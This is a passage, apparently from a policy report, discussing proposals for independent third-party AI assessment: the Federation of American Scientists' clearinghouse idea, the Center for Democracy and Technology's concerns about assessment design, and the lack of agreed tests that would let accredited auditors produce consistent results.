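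The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) deals with that problem more directly. It recommends a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by an opt-in industry fee. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't choose a lenient auditor or try several until one passed them. The weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless buyers or regulators insisted that they take part. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have also made federal agencies less independent, which could affect the clearinghouse.

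The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, is more worried about the assessments themselves. It thinks a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but points out that tests that reliably measure what assessors want are still very hard to build.

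This is also a problem for the clearinghouse, which its supporters compare to independent crash testing for cars. Crash testers have an agreed procedure, so an accreditation body can check whether a laboratory follows it. Without agreed tests for AI, a clearinghouse could assign a competent and independent auditor to every developer and still get results as far apart as 73.3 and 82.7. Accreditation could sensibly begin with narrow tests that laboratories can already repeat, such as the accuracy of a credit model on a fixed set of records, and add others as joint exercises show that laboratories can agree on them.
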